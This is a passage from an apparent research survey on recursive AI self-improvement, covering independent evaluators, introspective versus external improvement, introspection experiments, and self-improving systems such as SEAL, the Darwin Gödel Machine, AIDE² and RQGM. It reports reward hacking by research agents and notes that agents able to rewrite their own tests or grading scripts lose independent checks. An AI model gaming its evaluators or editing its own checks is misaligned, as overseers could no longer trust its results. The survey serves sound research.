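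The examples show that the three senses are distinct. The model that rates itself and the agent with an outside benchmark both run without human review, but only the agent receives outside information. The laboratory also receives outside information, but people approve its changes. A loop can also be closed in both of these senses without being closed by feedback. The agent that rewrites its instructions by a fixed recipe uses no outside information and has no human reviewer, yet it is open-loop because it never checks its results.

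If reviewers count as outside the system, each approval brings in a little outside information, so a loop completely closed to outside information must also be closed to human review. This does not follow if reviewers count as part of the system, as the researchers do in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* goes further and treats human supervision as just another source of information, distinguished mainly by its cost. This overlooks that a reviewer can reject a change for reasons that no score measures. Chen and colleagues describe "frame lock-in", in which a loop works well but optimizes for an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. Benchmark scores don't reveal this failure, because detecting it requires criteria from outside the loop, which a person may have.

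### Game rules, proof checkers and constitutions

The entry for Go is conditional because the answer depends on what counts as part of the system. If any information from people made a system open, no loop built around a language model could be closed, because language models learn from human writing before they start improving themselves.

Schaul avoids this by counting everything installed before the start as part of the system. Under his definition, the proof checker and a reward model trained on stored preferences are both inside the system. He also presents self-play, with the game inside the system, as a typical case of self-improvement. By the same reasoning, the fixed list of principles in Constitutional AI would be part of the system too.

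But this definition makes it rather easy to call a system closed. Suppose developers copied 10,000 software bugs and their tests into a sealed computer before the first round. The system would be closed because no information would enter after that, even though people had supplied every problem and test. The benchmark in the table counts as open only because its owners keep adding problems.

For self-improvement, it is more useful to ask whether the loop includes a judgement independent of the model. That requires an evaluator that the loop can't change and that isn't another copy of the model. A proof checker qualifies because it rejects an invalid proof however confident the model is, and the rules of Go qualify for the same reason. Zenil and colleagues likewise count formal verification and unchanging task criteria as possible sources of correction. But if an agent can rewrite its own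 tests, they no longer provide an independent check.

A constitution can't check an answer, so in Constitutional AI the model has to do it. If the model misunderstands a principle, it may repeatedly approve the same kind of violation. The constitution brings in information about what people want, but the judgement still comes from the model. The judgement would be independent if people or a separately developed model applied the same principles.

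By this test, loops that use proof checkers or game rules are open to outside judgement, even if no new facts about the world enter them. A loop in which the model applies a fixed constitution to itself is closed. The test also puts AlphaGo and the AI that reflects on its game rewards in the same category, while strawberry-calm's grid separates them. An error message from a crashed scaffold counts as outside judgement, as a proof checker does, provided the AI can't alter the program that produced it.

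An independent judgement can still be poor. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable evaluators, followed by software tests, learned judges, and then a model's confidence in its own answers. Tests can miss bugs, and a reward model that is fixed throughout training can still be exploited. Even a proof checker establishes only that a proof is valid, not that the theorem was worth proving. In Schaul's example, whether the theorems are worth proving depends on which conjectures go into the collection before the loop starts.

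## What separates introspective from external improvement

An independent evaluator can show whether a change helped, but something still has to come up with the change. *Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI* describes two ways an AI could come up with changes. It could examine and modify its own cognition (introspective), or take over the work of human researchers, such as reading papers, writing code and running experiments (extrospective).

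### Three criteria in one definition

The post's definition combines three criteria that don't have to go together. The first is identity, where the improver and the target are the same entity. The second is privileged access, a capacity for self-observations and self-modifications that "can't be made from outside". The third is method, since external improvement follows the ordinary research workflow. This implies that introspective improvement doesn't, although strawberry-calm never says so directly.

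SICA, the coding agent that wrote its own editing tools, meets the criterion of identity but neither of the others, because an engineer with the same files could have done the same work in the same way. Conversely, a model can make a privileged observation while someone else makes the improvement. For example, a model might have some internal sign that it is guessing, even when its answers look confident, and report this to an engineer, who changes the training data.

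Suppose a model rereads its written reasoning, notices that it keeps forgetting to convert units, and decides to convert them from then on. The model is both the improver and the target, and nobody would call this research. But anyone who read the same text could have noticed the omission, so the model has no privileged access to it.

Of the three, privileged access matters most. Identity depends on where one draws the system's boundary, and method is a matter of degree. Without privileged access, introspective improvement would just be external improvement that a system applies to itself, and the differences in speed and ease of monitoring that strawberry-calm predicts would need another explanation.

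The phrase "can't be made from outside" is too strong for a neural network, though. Anyone who has the weights can run the network and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a language model's internal computations are fully observable, unlike a person's. Therefore, nothing in a model is hidden from an observer with unlimited access and time.

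Researchers use weaker standards instead. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) says that a model has privileged access to a quantity if its internal states encode the quantity, the model can use it, and an observer who sees only the input and output text can't reliably recover it. Another standard, which Singh and colleagues attribute to Song and colleagues, requires the model's self-report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. By that standard, a model could have privileged access to a fact about itself even if researchers could discover it with a week of analysis.

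### Three related distinctions

In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen distinguishes a narrow sense of RSI from AI-automated research. In the narrow sense, an AI instance rewrites the algorithm it is running on. Lermen takes this sense from Yudkowsky's 2008 writing, quoting the phrase "rewriting your own source code in RAM". For example, an AI might realise that its working memory is too small for research and directly enlarge it. An automated researcher might notice the same weakness but not know how to fix it, because it doesn't understand the network, whether its own or another model's. It would mostly curate data, tune parameters and improve training environments, as human researchers do.

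Lermen's distinction depends on whether the AI understands its own workings and can edit them directly. That understanding doesn't have to be privileged. If someone invented an architecture that any competent engineer could read, an AI built on it could rewrite itself in the narrow sense while knowing nothing about itself that the engineers didn't. Lermen thinks narrow RSI may eventually arrive in roughly this way, after automated researchers discover more interpretable architectures. A model could also have privileged access without understanding, as when it detects that something in its processing is unusual but doesn't know what to do about it.

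A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, distinguishes "easy" from "hard" RSI. In easy RSI, AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. In hard RSI, an AI changes more than the values of its weights, and produces a version of itself that has exactly the same memories and goals but uses computing power or data more efficiently. The post's admittedly unrealistic example is a language model that swaps some of its layers for a different kind of network without damaging itself.

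One commenter asked how a "new version" differs from a successor. The reply was that GPT-5 training GPT-6 would be easy RSI, whereas GPT-5 turning itself into something else without losing any stored information would be hard RSI. This distinction depends on what survives the change, not on how the AI knows what to change. An AI could do hard RSI by external means if it used ordinary engineering to convert its own network. Adjusting its own weights through pure introspection would not count as hard RSI, because only numerical values would change. Read literally, the definition might even include SICA, since writing a more efficient tool changes the harness and leaves the model's memories alone, but the post is clearly about changes of architecture.

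*Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) draws the most developed of these distinctions. It describes metacognitive learning as a process that oversees ordinary learning. The process uses knowledge of the agent's abilities, the tasks and the available ways of learning to plan what to learn and how, and it evaluates whether the plan is working. It is intrinsic if the agent does these things itself, and extrinsic if people do them, either directly or through a fixed mechanism they designed. Since people program every agent, Liu and van der Schaar look at who makes the decisions during learning.

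They illustrate the difference with three systems:

- STaR trains a model on those of its own reasoning traces that led to correct answers. The model generates the material, but its designers fix the tasks, the order and the training method, so the control is largely extrinsic.
- Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps track of its skills and chooses what to learn next. It did better than versions that followed an external curriculum, including one designed by experts. Its method of acquiring a skill never changes, however.
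- Generative Agents are simulated characters in a game-like world. They periodically reflect on what has happened to them and store conclusions that affect their later plans.

Liu and van der Schaar think these cases suggest that intrinsic control leads to more sustained progress, but say the hypothesis still needs systematic study. The three systems also do very different things, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of who is in control.

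"Intrinsic" here means that the agent has control, not that it has privileged access. An agent that chose its own experiments and learned only from logs and scores would be intrinsic, but strawberry-calm would call its improvement external. A fixed training procedure could use a model's privileged reports about its own confidence. That would be extrinsic, even though the information came from introspection.

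### Four hard cases and four meanings of "self"

"Self" can refer to the running instance, the weights, the model line or the laboratory, and the choice often determines whether a case counts as self-improvement. An instance is one copy of a model working on one task. A model line is the succession of versions that a developer treats as the same product.

| Case | What changes | Does the running instance change? | Which "self" improves? |
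|---|---|---|---|
| **A model edits its own prompt** | Instructions in the harness | Yes, if the new text enters its current context | The instance, or later instances that start from the new prompt |
| **A model chooses its own fine-tuning data** | The weights of the next version | No | The model line |
| **An agent rewrites a copy of its code** | The harness of the copy | No | The line of agents |
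| **A model uses interpretability tools on its own weights** | The weights, if it makes an edit | Only if the edit reaches the copy that is running | The weights, or the model line |

A prompt is text that a person can read, edit and paste into another model, so changing it requires no privileged access. But the reason for the change might still depend on such access. A model could add "look up dates before stating them" because of an internal signal that it was unsure about dates, or because it had read a list of its past mistakes. The new prompt would be identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the edit alone whether the improvement was introspective.

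Choosing fine-tuning data raises the same problem, but the instance is further removed from the improvement. A model might pick 5,000 examples, but a training algorithm then computes the new weights, and the instance that picked them never benefits. Liu and van der Schaar cite evidence that language-model agents can identify training tasks that would help them, but this doesn't show that the agents do so by introspection. To show that, researchers would have to give a second model the first one's transcripts, let it choose data for the first model, and find that its choices worked less well than the first model's own.

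An agent that rewrites a copy of its code is improving itself if "self" means the design both copies share, but improving another program if "self" means the running instance. Some agents avoid this ambiguity by editing their code while it runs, but this only changes when the edit takes effect, because the agent has the same information about its code either way.

Editing the harness also leaves most of what determines the agent's behaviour unchanged. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that Gödel Agent's self-modification is only partial, because it can rewrite the code that calls its model but not the model itself. If the whole agent is supposed to improve, any part of it may eventually need to change.

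Interpretability tools help researchers work out what a network's internal numbers represent. A model could load a file containing its own weights, use such tools to find the neurons behind a recurring mistake, and edit them. By the criterion of access, this improvement is external, though it looks like introspection because the improver and the target have the same weights. The model is like a neurologist looking at a scan of her own brain, since a colleague with the same scan would see the same things. A laboratory could allow only the model to open the file, but that advantage would disappear as soon as someone else got permission. The improvement could still be RSI in Lermen's narrow sense if the tools gave the model a real understanding of its own algorithm.

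Finally, "self" can mean the laboratory. Everything that a company's staff and AI systems do to improve its models then counts as self-improvement. The distinction between introspective and external improvement stops being useful, because an engineer inspecting a model is part of the same "self" as the model.

### Whether reasoning about reasoning changes anything

A commenter on *Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI* objected that a chain of thought leaves a model's mechanism unchanged until further training. The commenter also doubted that a single instance can improve itself introspectively at all. If thinking about one's thinking just means watching for errors such as confirmation bias, the commenter argued, then the only self-improvement comes from training after the task.

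The best reply is that a fixed mechanism can carry out different computations. Installing a new program lets a computer do something new without changing its processor. Similarly, a model's next step depends on both its weights and its context, so if the model works out a better method early in its chain of thought, that text can influence every later step. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out that a single pass through a standard language model runs in one direction, from the first layer to the last, but writing a chain of thought lets the model work repeatedly on its own earlier output. They add that this repetition acts on tokens and doesn't give the model a description of how its weights work.

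The reply shows that an instance can get better during a task, but the gain is lost with the context unless the harness saves it or training incorporates it. The commenter is therefore right that reasoning alone doesn't produce lasting change, and is wrong only if "mechanism" includes everything that determines the model's behaviour. The reply doesn't settle whether the model has privileged access, because a chain of thought is readable text and anyone with the weights can recompute the activations that go with it.

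### Comparing a model with an outside observer

The most direct test of privileged access is whether a model knows more about itself than an equally well-informed outsider. An experiment on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, shows why the outsider is necessary. One study found that a language model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence, which looks like introspection. Aoki and colleagues explain that Song and colleagues then varied the request as well as the setting. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model usually reported a high temperature, whatever the real one was, and when asked for a "factual" sentence, it usually reported a low one. A different model that read the same request and sentence could also infer the temperature, and self-reflection was no more accurate.

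*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two other comparisons, which gave mixed results. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It predicted that behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour, which suggests that the first model had information that the records lacked. Song and colleagues compared models' stated judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The study covered 21 models, according to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang.

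*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports another negative result. The researchers trained two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge claims about how a model would behave if its input changed. Each model trained on data about itself in one version of the experiment and on data about the other model in another. Training made the models much better at predicting their own behaviour, but they learned to predict each other just as well. The models seem to have learned from the data rather than from introspection.

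*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found an advantage by a different method, testing how much an explanation of a model's answer helps a predictor work out what that model will do in other cases. Explanations from the model itself helped more than explanations from models in other families. Some of this advantage could come from the model's access to its own reasoning trace, which the outside models didn't see. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce reasoning traces, also showed an advantage.

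Even the positive results may not involve the kind of knowledge that helps with improvement. Singh and colleagues note that Binder's finding is consistent with a model simulating its own processing, or predicting its answer by starting to work it out. An outsider without the weights can't do this, so the access is privileged. However, a model that simulates itself making a mistake will predict the wrong answer, and the simulation won't show that the answer is wrong or what caused the mistake.

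### Injecting a concept and asking about it

In another group of experiments, researchers change a model's internal state and check whether the model notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used concept injection. He recorded a model's activations when it was about to respond to "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a vector, or list of numbers, that roughly represents the word's concept. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

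A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept. If it had mentioned the concept first, it could have inferred the injection from its own output. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The released Claude models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model would normally answer no. It didn't say yes more often, so the vectors weren't simply making it more agreeable.

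Another of his experiments is closer to something a self-improving system could use. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", at the start of a model's reply and later asked whether the model had meant it. Normally, the model called it an accident. But if they had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the inserted word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. This suggests that the model checks an output against its earlier internal state, which could help it catch unplanned outputs.

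*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up involving researchers from Anthropic and MIT, looked for the cause of the detections in open models. It found a two-stage circuit in Gemma3-27B. By default, one group of features leads the model to answer that it detects nothing. Features in earlier layers respond to the disturbance and suppress that default. The circuit was absent before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. At that point, the model reported injections about 40% of the time, whether or not one had occurred.

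The same study suggests that ordinary tests underestimate the ability. Assistants learn to deny having thoughts, so the researchers removed the direction in the model's activations associated with refusals. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The rate at which the model both detected an injection and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) found that injecting a concept into a model can leave a detectable trace. The researchers injected the concept only while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, then asked about it in the second. By then the injection had stopped, but the model could still draw on stored activations from the first turn. With the most helpful prompts, accuracy reached 84.0%.

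### What the detections mean

Singh and colleagues think that models may only be detecting that something is unusual. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is strange" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which nobody touched the activations, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected real injections with few false alarms, much as Claude had, but they also often classified the strange prompts as injections. Even when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, the models couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Gemma-3-27B also failed this harder test.

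Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. A simple classifier given only the input words, before the model had processed them, predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. When the researchers trained the labelling probe on shuffled data, so that its labels no longer matched the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. The models could therefore have produced the original results by understanding the text, without introspection.

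Their definition of introspection requires a model to represent something about its own states, the way some computer programs can obtain and use descriptions of their own variables. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number crosses a threshold wouldn't qualify, however accurate it was. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) rejects part of this argument. It counts detecting an anomaly as a form of introspective access if the report depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on the model's own output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words.

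For self-improvement, how much information the detection provides matters more than whether it deserves to be called introspection. A model that can't distinguish a strange prompt from an altered network can't determine which one to repair. Some models may not even be able to identify the injected concept. According to Singh and colleagues, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models notice an anomaly without being able to identify the concept. Lindsey's stricter scoring shows that Claude sometimes can, but an ability that usually signals only that something is wrong gives an improver little information about what to fix.

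### Training models to read and control their states

Developers might be able to train models to have introspective access. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to report precise facts about their own processing, such as how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. After ordinary training, the reports closely tracked the true values. The researchers then changed the neuron's activation while the model was running. If the model was reading the neuron, its report should have followed the new value.

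When Llama-3.2-1B was trained to report a neuron's activation on a given word, it often estimated the activation from other cues instead of reading the neuron, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. It did fairly well on neurons in early layers when the word came just before the question, with correlations as high as 0.86 in the second layer. For neurons in late layers, its reports were no better than chance unless the word was the last one in the text. Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by including replaced activation values in the training, so that only a model that read the neuron could answer correctly. The skill then carried over to new positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers left out of the training.

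A model can gain real access to some of its internal states. But in this experiment, researchers had to choose each neuron and measure its activation before they could teach the model to report it. The model gained an introspective ability through external improvement, and it reported quantities the researchers could already measure directly.

Reporting a state is also different from changing it. In another of his experiments, Lindsey asked models to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The word's concept was more active than normal even when he told them not to think about it, but it was more active still when he told them to. This shows some control over internal states, but the prompt named the word, so the models didn't need privileged access to know what to activate.

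Aoki and colleagues removed that help in an experiment resembling neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a signal derived from it. A model had to output the same fixed sentence 50 times and maximise a score it received after each attempt, without being told how the scoring worked. In one condition, the score rose when a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, measured a more positive representation of the sentence. In another it rose when the representation was more negative, and in a third it was random. The output stayed the same, so the model could raise its score only by changing how it processed the sentence.

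The researchers tested two Llama and two Qwen models on sentiment, moral acceptability and truth. On the sentiment task, the representations at the middle layer became more positive in all three conditions, including the one that rewarded negativity, so the feedback did not cause most of that change. Across all tasks, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a statistically significant effect in the right direction. All the effects were small (less than half a standard deviation), and more than half of the significant ones came from the sentiment task.

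The 120 comparisons are not independent, because they include several layers of the same models and two measures of the same sessions. The probes were also imperfect, averaging 73.1% accuracy. Aoki and colleagues caution that failing their test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability, and that other models might do better. Still, of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing privileged self-modification, and it found at most a weak and inconsistent effect. Even a strong effect would have lasted only as long as the conversation.

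### The introspection-threshold argument

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that introspection is required to sustain self-improvement without outside help. They start from John von Neumann's work in the 1940s on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann thought that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. His design for a self-reproducing machine contains a constructor, a copier, a controller and a blueprint of all three. The constructor builds a new machine from the blueprint, the copier duplicates the blueprint, and the controller attaches the duplicate to the new machine. A change to the blueprint can therefore pass to later generations.

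The software counterpart is a result in the theory of computation called Kleene's second recursion theorem. Write run(x) for what a program x does when it runs. For every procedure f that turns one program into another and always finishes, there is a program e such that

run(e) = run(f(e)).

In other words, e behaves as if f had already transformed its code. A standard consequence is that a program can obtain a complete copy of its own code and compute with it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use this to construct a program that improves itself in three steps:

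1. It simulates its own code for a limited number of steps. Without the limit, the simulation might never finish.
2. It evaluates the result.
3. It modifies the code in response and outputs the new version, which can repeat the process.

They conjecture that, within their formal model, a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with this kind of architecture. Below the threshold, they expect errors to accumulate or progress to level off. After surveying the evidence, they conclude that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models know their abilities only partly, predict their own behaviour weakly, detect their errors unreliably, and make shallow changes to themselves. The biggest obstacle is access to the weights. There is no established evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights, which are far too large to fit in a context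 window.

The theorem shows that self-simulating programs can exist, but not whether a given language model is one. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang acknowledge this, and present their view of current models as an assessment based on architecture and experiments. The mathematics also doesn't guarantee that a modified program will be better. That depends on the evaluator, and they prove that no general procedure can always decide whether a change is an improvement. In addition to their own explanation for why existing systems level off, they recognize model collapse as a separate cause. Model collapse is the degradation that can follow when models train on AI-generated data, and it would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

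The argument applies less to external improvement. Its main proof of necessity concerns self-contained systems, which must get their description of themselves from within. AI agents at a laboratory can open weight files, read documentation and run outside tests, so they could keep improving models without crossing the threshold.

"Introspection" also has a different meaning here. The program in the proof has a complete description of itself, but that description is ordinary code, so any other computer with a copy could run the same simulation. If the conjecture is correct, a self-contained improver needs a complete description of itself but no information that is unavailable to outsiders.

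### From access to a power to improve

To improve itself introspectively, a model would have to discover something useful about itself that an equally equipped outsider would miss, choose a change based on that discovery, and perform better as a result. The introspective access shown so far doesn't amount to this ability. The concept-injection experiments tested only discovery, and the models discovered a disturbance that researchers had planted. The neurofeedback experiment tested control, but the target was an arbitrary score, so success wouldn't have made the models better at any task.

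This could change. Lindsey found that the most capable models he tested generally did best, and the gains from removing refusals suggest that some models can detect more than they normally report. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions but neither universal nor reliable.

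In a convincing test, a model would choose its own training data or harness edits, and a second model with the same transcripts, tools and computing budget would also make these choices for the first. If the first model's own choices consistently led to larger gains on new tasks, its access to itself would be providing an advantage that external research could not match with the same computing budget.

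## Which combinations have been built and what they achieved

No experiment has yet shown a model using privileged access to get better at a task. The introspective systems below therefore meet a weaker standard, which requires only that a model work on its own answers or weights without a separate improver. Introspective and external systems can each run in a loop open or closed to outside information, which gives four combinations.

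### Self-correction without outside feedback

In the simplest loop that is both introspective and closed, a model answers a question, criticises its answer and answers again, without being told whether the first answer was right. Early papers reported that this helped, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of the gains depended on outside information. In two well-known methods, the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it never changed an answer that was already right.

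With that help, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 questions, so the fall over two rounds amounts to 13 answers. GPT-3.5, which was tested on the full test sets, dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% in a single round on common-sense questions. The wrong options in those questions often look relevant, and a request to reconsider may push the model towards them. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also lost accuracy, and changing the wording of the feedback prompt didn't prevent it.

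Huang and colleagues also objected to comparisons between methods that used different numbers of responses. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. When both methods used nine responses per problem on GSM8K, debate scored 83.0% and a majority vote over independent answers scored 88.2%. Another reported gain disappeared when they put fuller instructions in the first prompt. The model then scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction reduced that to 75.1%.

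Results for newer models are more mixed. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral one chance to revise each answer, without feedback. The largest gains came on SAT problems, where the task is to make each letter in a logical formula true or false so that every clause, such as "A or not B or C", holds. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0% on these problems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%.

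Elsewhere the gains were smaller, and a few scores fell. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a benchmark of hard reasoning tasks, Haiku corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong. On SAT, no model changed more than 2.1% from right to wrong. Haiku also did worse at the word game Codenames, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, whether or not the clue was good. Stav and colleagues had two AI judges rate how easily a model could check its answers to each kind of BBEH task. The ratings correlated with the average gain at 0.65.

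These results don't fully answer the objection about budgets. Self-correction used two or three model calls per answer, and Stav and colleagues compared it with a single call, not with a majority vote using the same number of calls. The objection is probably weaker for SAT, because checking the clauses gives grounds for rejecting a wrong solution, which a vote doesn't provide.

The models revised only once, so the experiment can't show when the gains stop, but other work suggests that more revision doesn't help for long. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small language models, accuracy eventually falls as self-correction gets longer. Chen and colleagues describe a study called Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount they changed each round fell by 55%, and they mostly reworded what they already had. A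 single outside check in the third round restarted progress.

### A model that writes its own training material

Self-correction improves an answer but leaves the model as it was. SEAL, a system described by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, makes a lasting change to the weights. The model writes a "self-edit", which consists of training material or training settings, and a fine-tuning procedure applies it. In the main experiment, each round had four steps:

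1. The model read a passage and wrote several self-edits, each a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. Fine-tuning on each self-edit produced a separate updated copy of the model.
3. Each copy answered questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The self-edit that had helped most became a training example for the original model, which learned to write more like it.

Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open-weight model, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without training on the passages and 33.5% after training on the passages alone. Adding statements that the model had written raised the score to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write better statements, the model scored 47.0%, and further rounds added little. The loop was open because the questions and reference answers came with the passages.

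In another experiment, a smaller model chose how to transform the examples in visual puzzles and how to train on them. Zweiger and colleagues tested five of these self-edits on each of only eight puzzles, and the success rate rose from 20% (8 of 40) to 72.5% (29 of 40). They had picked puzzles that a good training configuration could solve, and the best configuration designed by people solved all of them.

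SEAL's gains don't accumulate reliably. When the model learned from passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. Each self-edit also took 30 to 45 seconds to test, because the system had to fine-tune and evaluate a whole model.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues classify SEAL's updates as made by the model itself because it writes the material that changes its weights. But the model sees only the passage or puzzle and can't inspect its weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that SEAL's self-edits can contain only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. Zweiger and colleagues point out that a separate teacher model could write the edits and learn from how much they helped the student. Using a teacher would make the improvement external, though the method would be nearly the same.

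Zweiger and colleagues' results don't show that Qwen had useful knowledge of itself either. Before Qwen learned to write better self-edits, training on its own statements raised its score to 39.7%, while training on statements written by GPT-4.1 raised it to 46.3%. When Qwen learned from 200 passages at once, its own statements led to a higher score than GPT-4.1's, 41.0% compared with 39.4%. A fair test would give GPT-4.1 the same training in writing for Qwen. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that SEAL learned to break passages into simple facts, which would probably help other models too.

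The SEAL paper also proposes letting the model write its own test questions while it can still see the passage. This would make SEAL usable on text without reference answers, but it would remove most of the outside judgement from the loop.

### Agents that improve against outside tests

External improvement in an open loop has produced some large gains. Zhang and colleagues report that their coding agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, the subset of SWE-bench tasks that people have checked for solvability. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, DGM rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents changed only their harness, adding features such as better editing tools and ways to manage long inputs.

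Each round, DGM chooses an agent from its archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it. The researchers set the rules for choosing agents and keeping the archive, and DGM couldn't edit them. To save money, they tested every agent on a few tasks first and gave only the more promising ones more tasks, so some scores are more reliable than others.

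In DGM's Polyglot experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes to the agent's code, but a different model, o3-mini, solved the benchmark tasks. The experiment therefore counts as self-improvement only if "self" means the agent's code.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that improves a research agent. The research agent edits code repeatedly to raise a measured score, for example by training a more accurate model. An outer agent rewrites this inner agent's code and tests each new version on research tasks, with a fixed spending limit per task. While the inner agent works, it sees a public score for its solutions. It then submits one solution per task, and the system scores these on hidden data. The grade of agent a is its average hidden score over T tasks:

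g(a) = (1/T) Σ rₜ(xₜ).

Here xₜ is the solution that the agent submits for task t, and rₜ gives its hidden score. A rewrite replaces the current best agent only if its grade is higher. The spending limit prevents an agent from winning by using more computation, and the hidden data makes it harder to win by exploiting quirks in the public score.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven were accepted, the last at step 85, and they raised the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two more runs produced only two and four accepted rewrites.

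Picking the best of many noisy grades favours lucky agents, so results on tasks outside the selection process are stronger evidence. The final agent matched or beat Weco's production agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything used for selection. However, the agent from step 47 beat the final one on two of the four, so the later rewrites didn't help everywhere.

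Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. The agents had to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, and the researchers checked whether programs that ran faster in an isolated test also ran faster in real training. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, although the grade didn't measure it. Weco's production agent had a rate of 39%, but with only 38 cases, that is a difference of about three cases from the final agent.

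Some of the accepted code did nothing useful. For example, one new rule was meant to avoid solutions with unusually lucky scores, but it never changed which solution the agent chose. The final agent also included a patch that stopped one task's scoring script from crashing whenever a single test case failed. The repair seems reasonable, but it shows that the agent's code could affect how the agent was graded, and part of the rise in the grade may come from that patch.

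The improver stayed the same throughout the main run. Weco's production agent proposed every rewrite using Claude Opus 4.7, while the inner agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether the agent from step 47 could take over as the improver. They ran the outer loop three times with each agent as the improver, for 50 steps per run. The average final grades were 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with Weco's agent. They consider the test inconclusive because the results varied widely between runs.

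### Judges that evolve with the agents

The remaining combination, external and closed, would have an AI do the research and an AI judge the results, without outside information. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, come close with a system called RQGM. Its agents and judges share a codebase, and a further agent edits both. The search runs in periods called epochs:

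1. During an epoch, one judge stays fixed and scores the agents' work.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival judges and tests them on examples whose correct verdicts it already has.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current judge if it does better on those examples.
4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old judge, so that agents scored by different standards don't compete.

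RQGM still gets outside information from examples with known verdicts, including human grades for mathematical proofs, accept-or-reject decisions on scientific papers, and code changes that developers accepted or rejected. For coding agents, it also runs ordinary software tests. However, its paper-writing and proof-writing agents receive scores only from AI judges.

The replacement rule limits how much worse a judge can get by mistake. Let Q be a judge's true score on the full set of examples, and suppose that every estimate of Q is within η of the truth. If the new judge has the highest estimate, its true score is at least that estimate minus η. Its estimate is at least as high as the old judge's, which in turn is at least the old judge's true score minus η. Therefore

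Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

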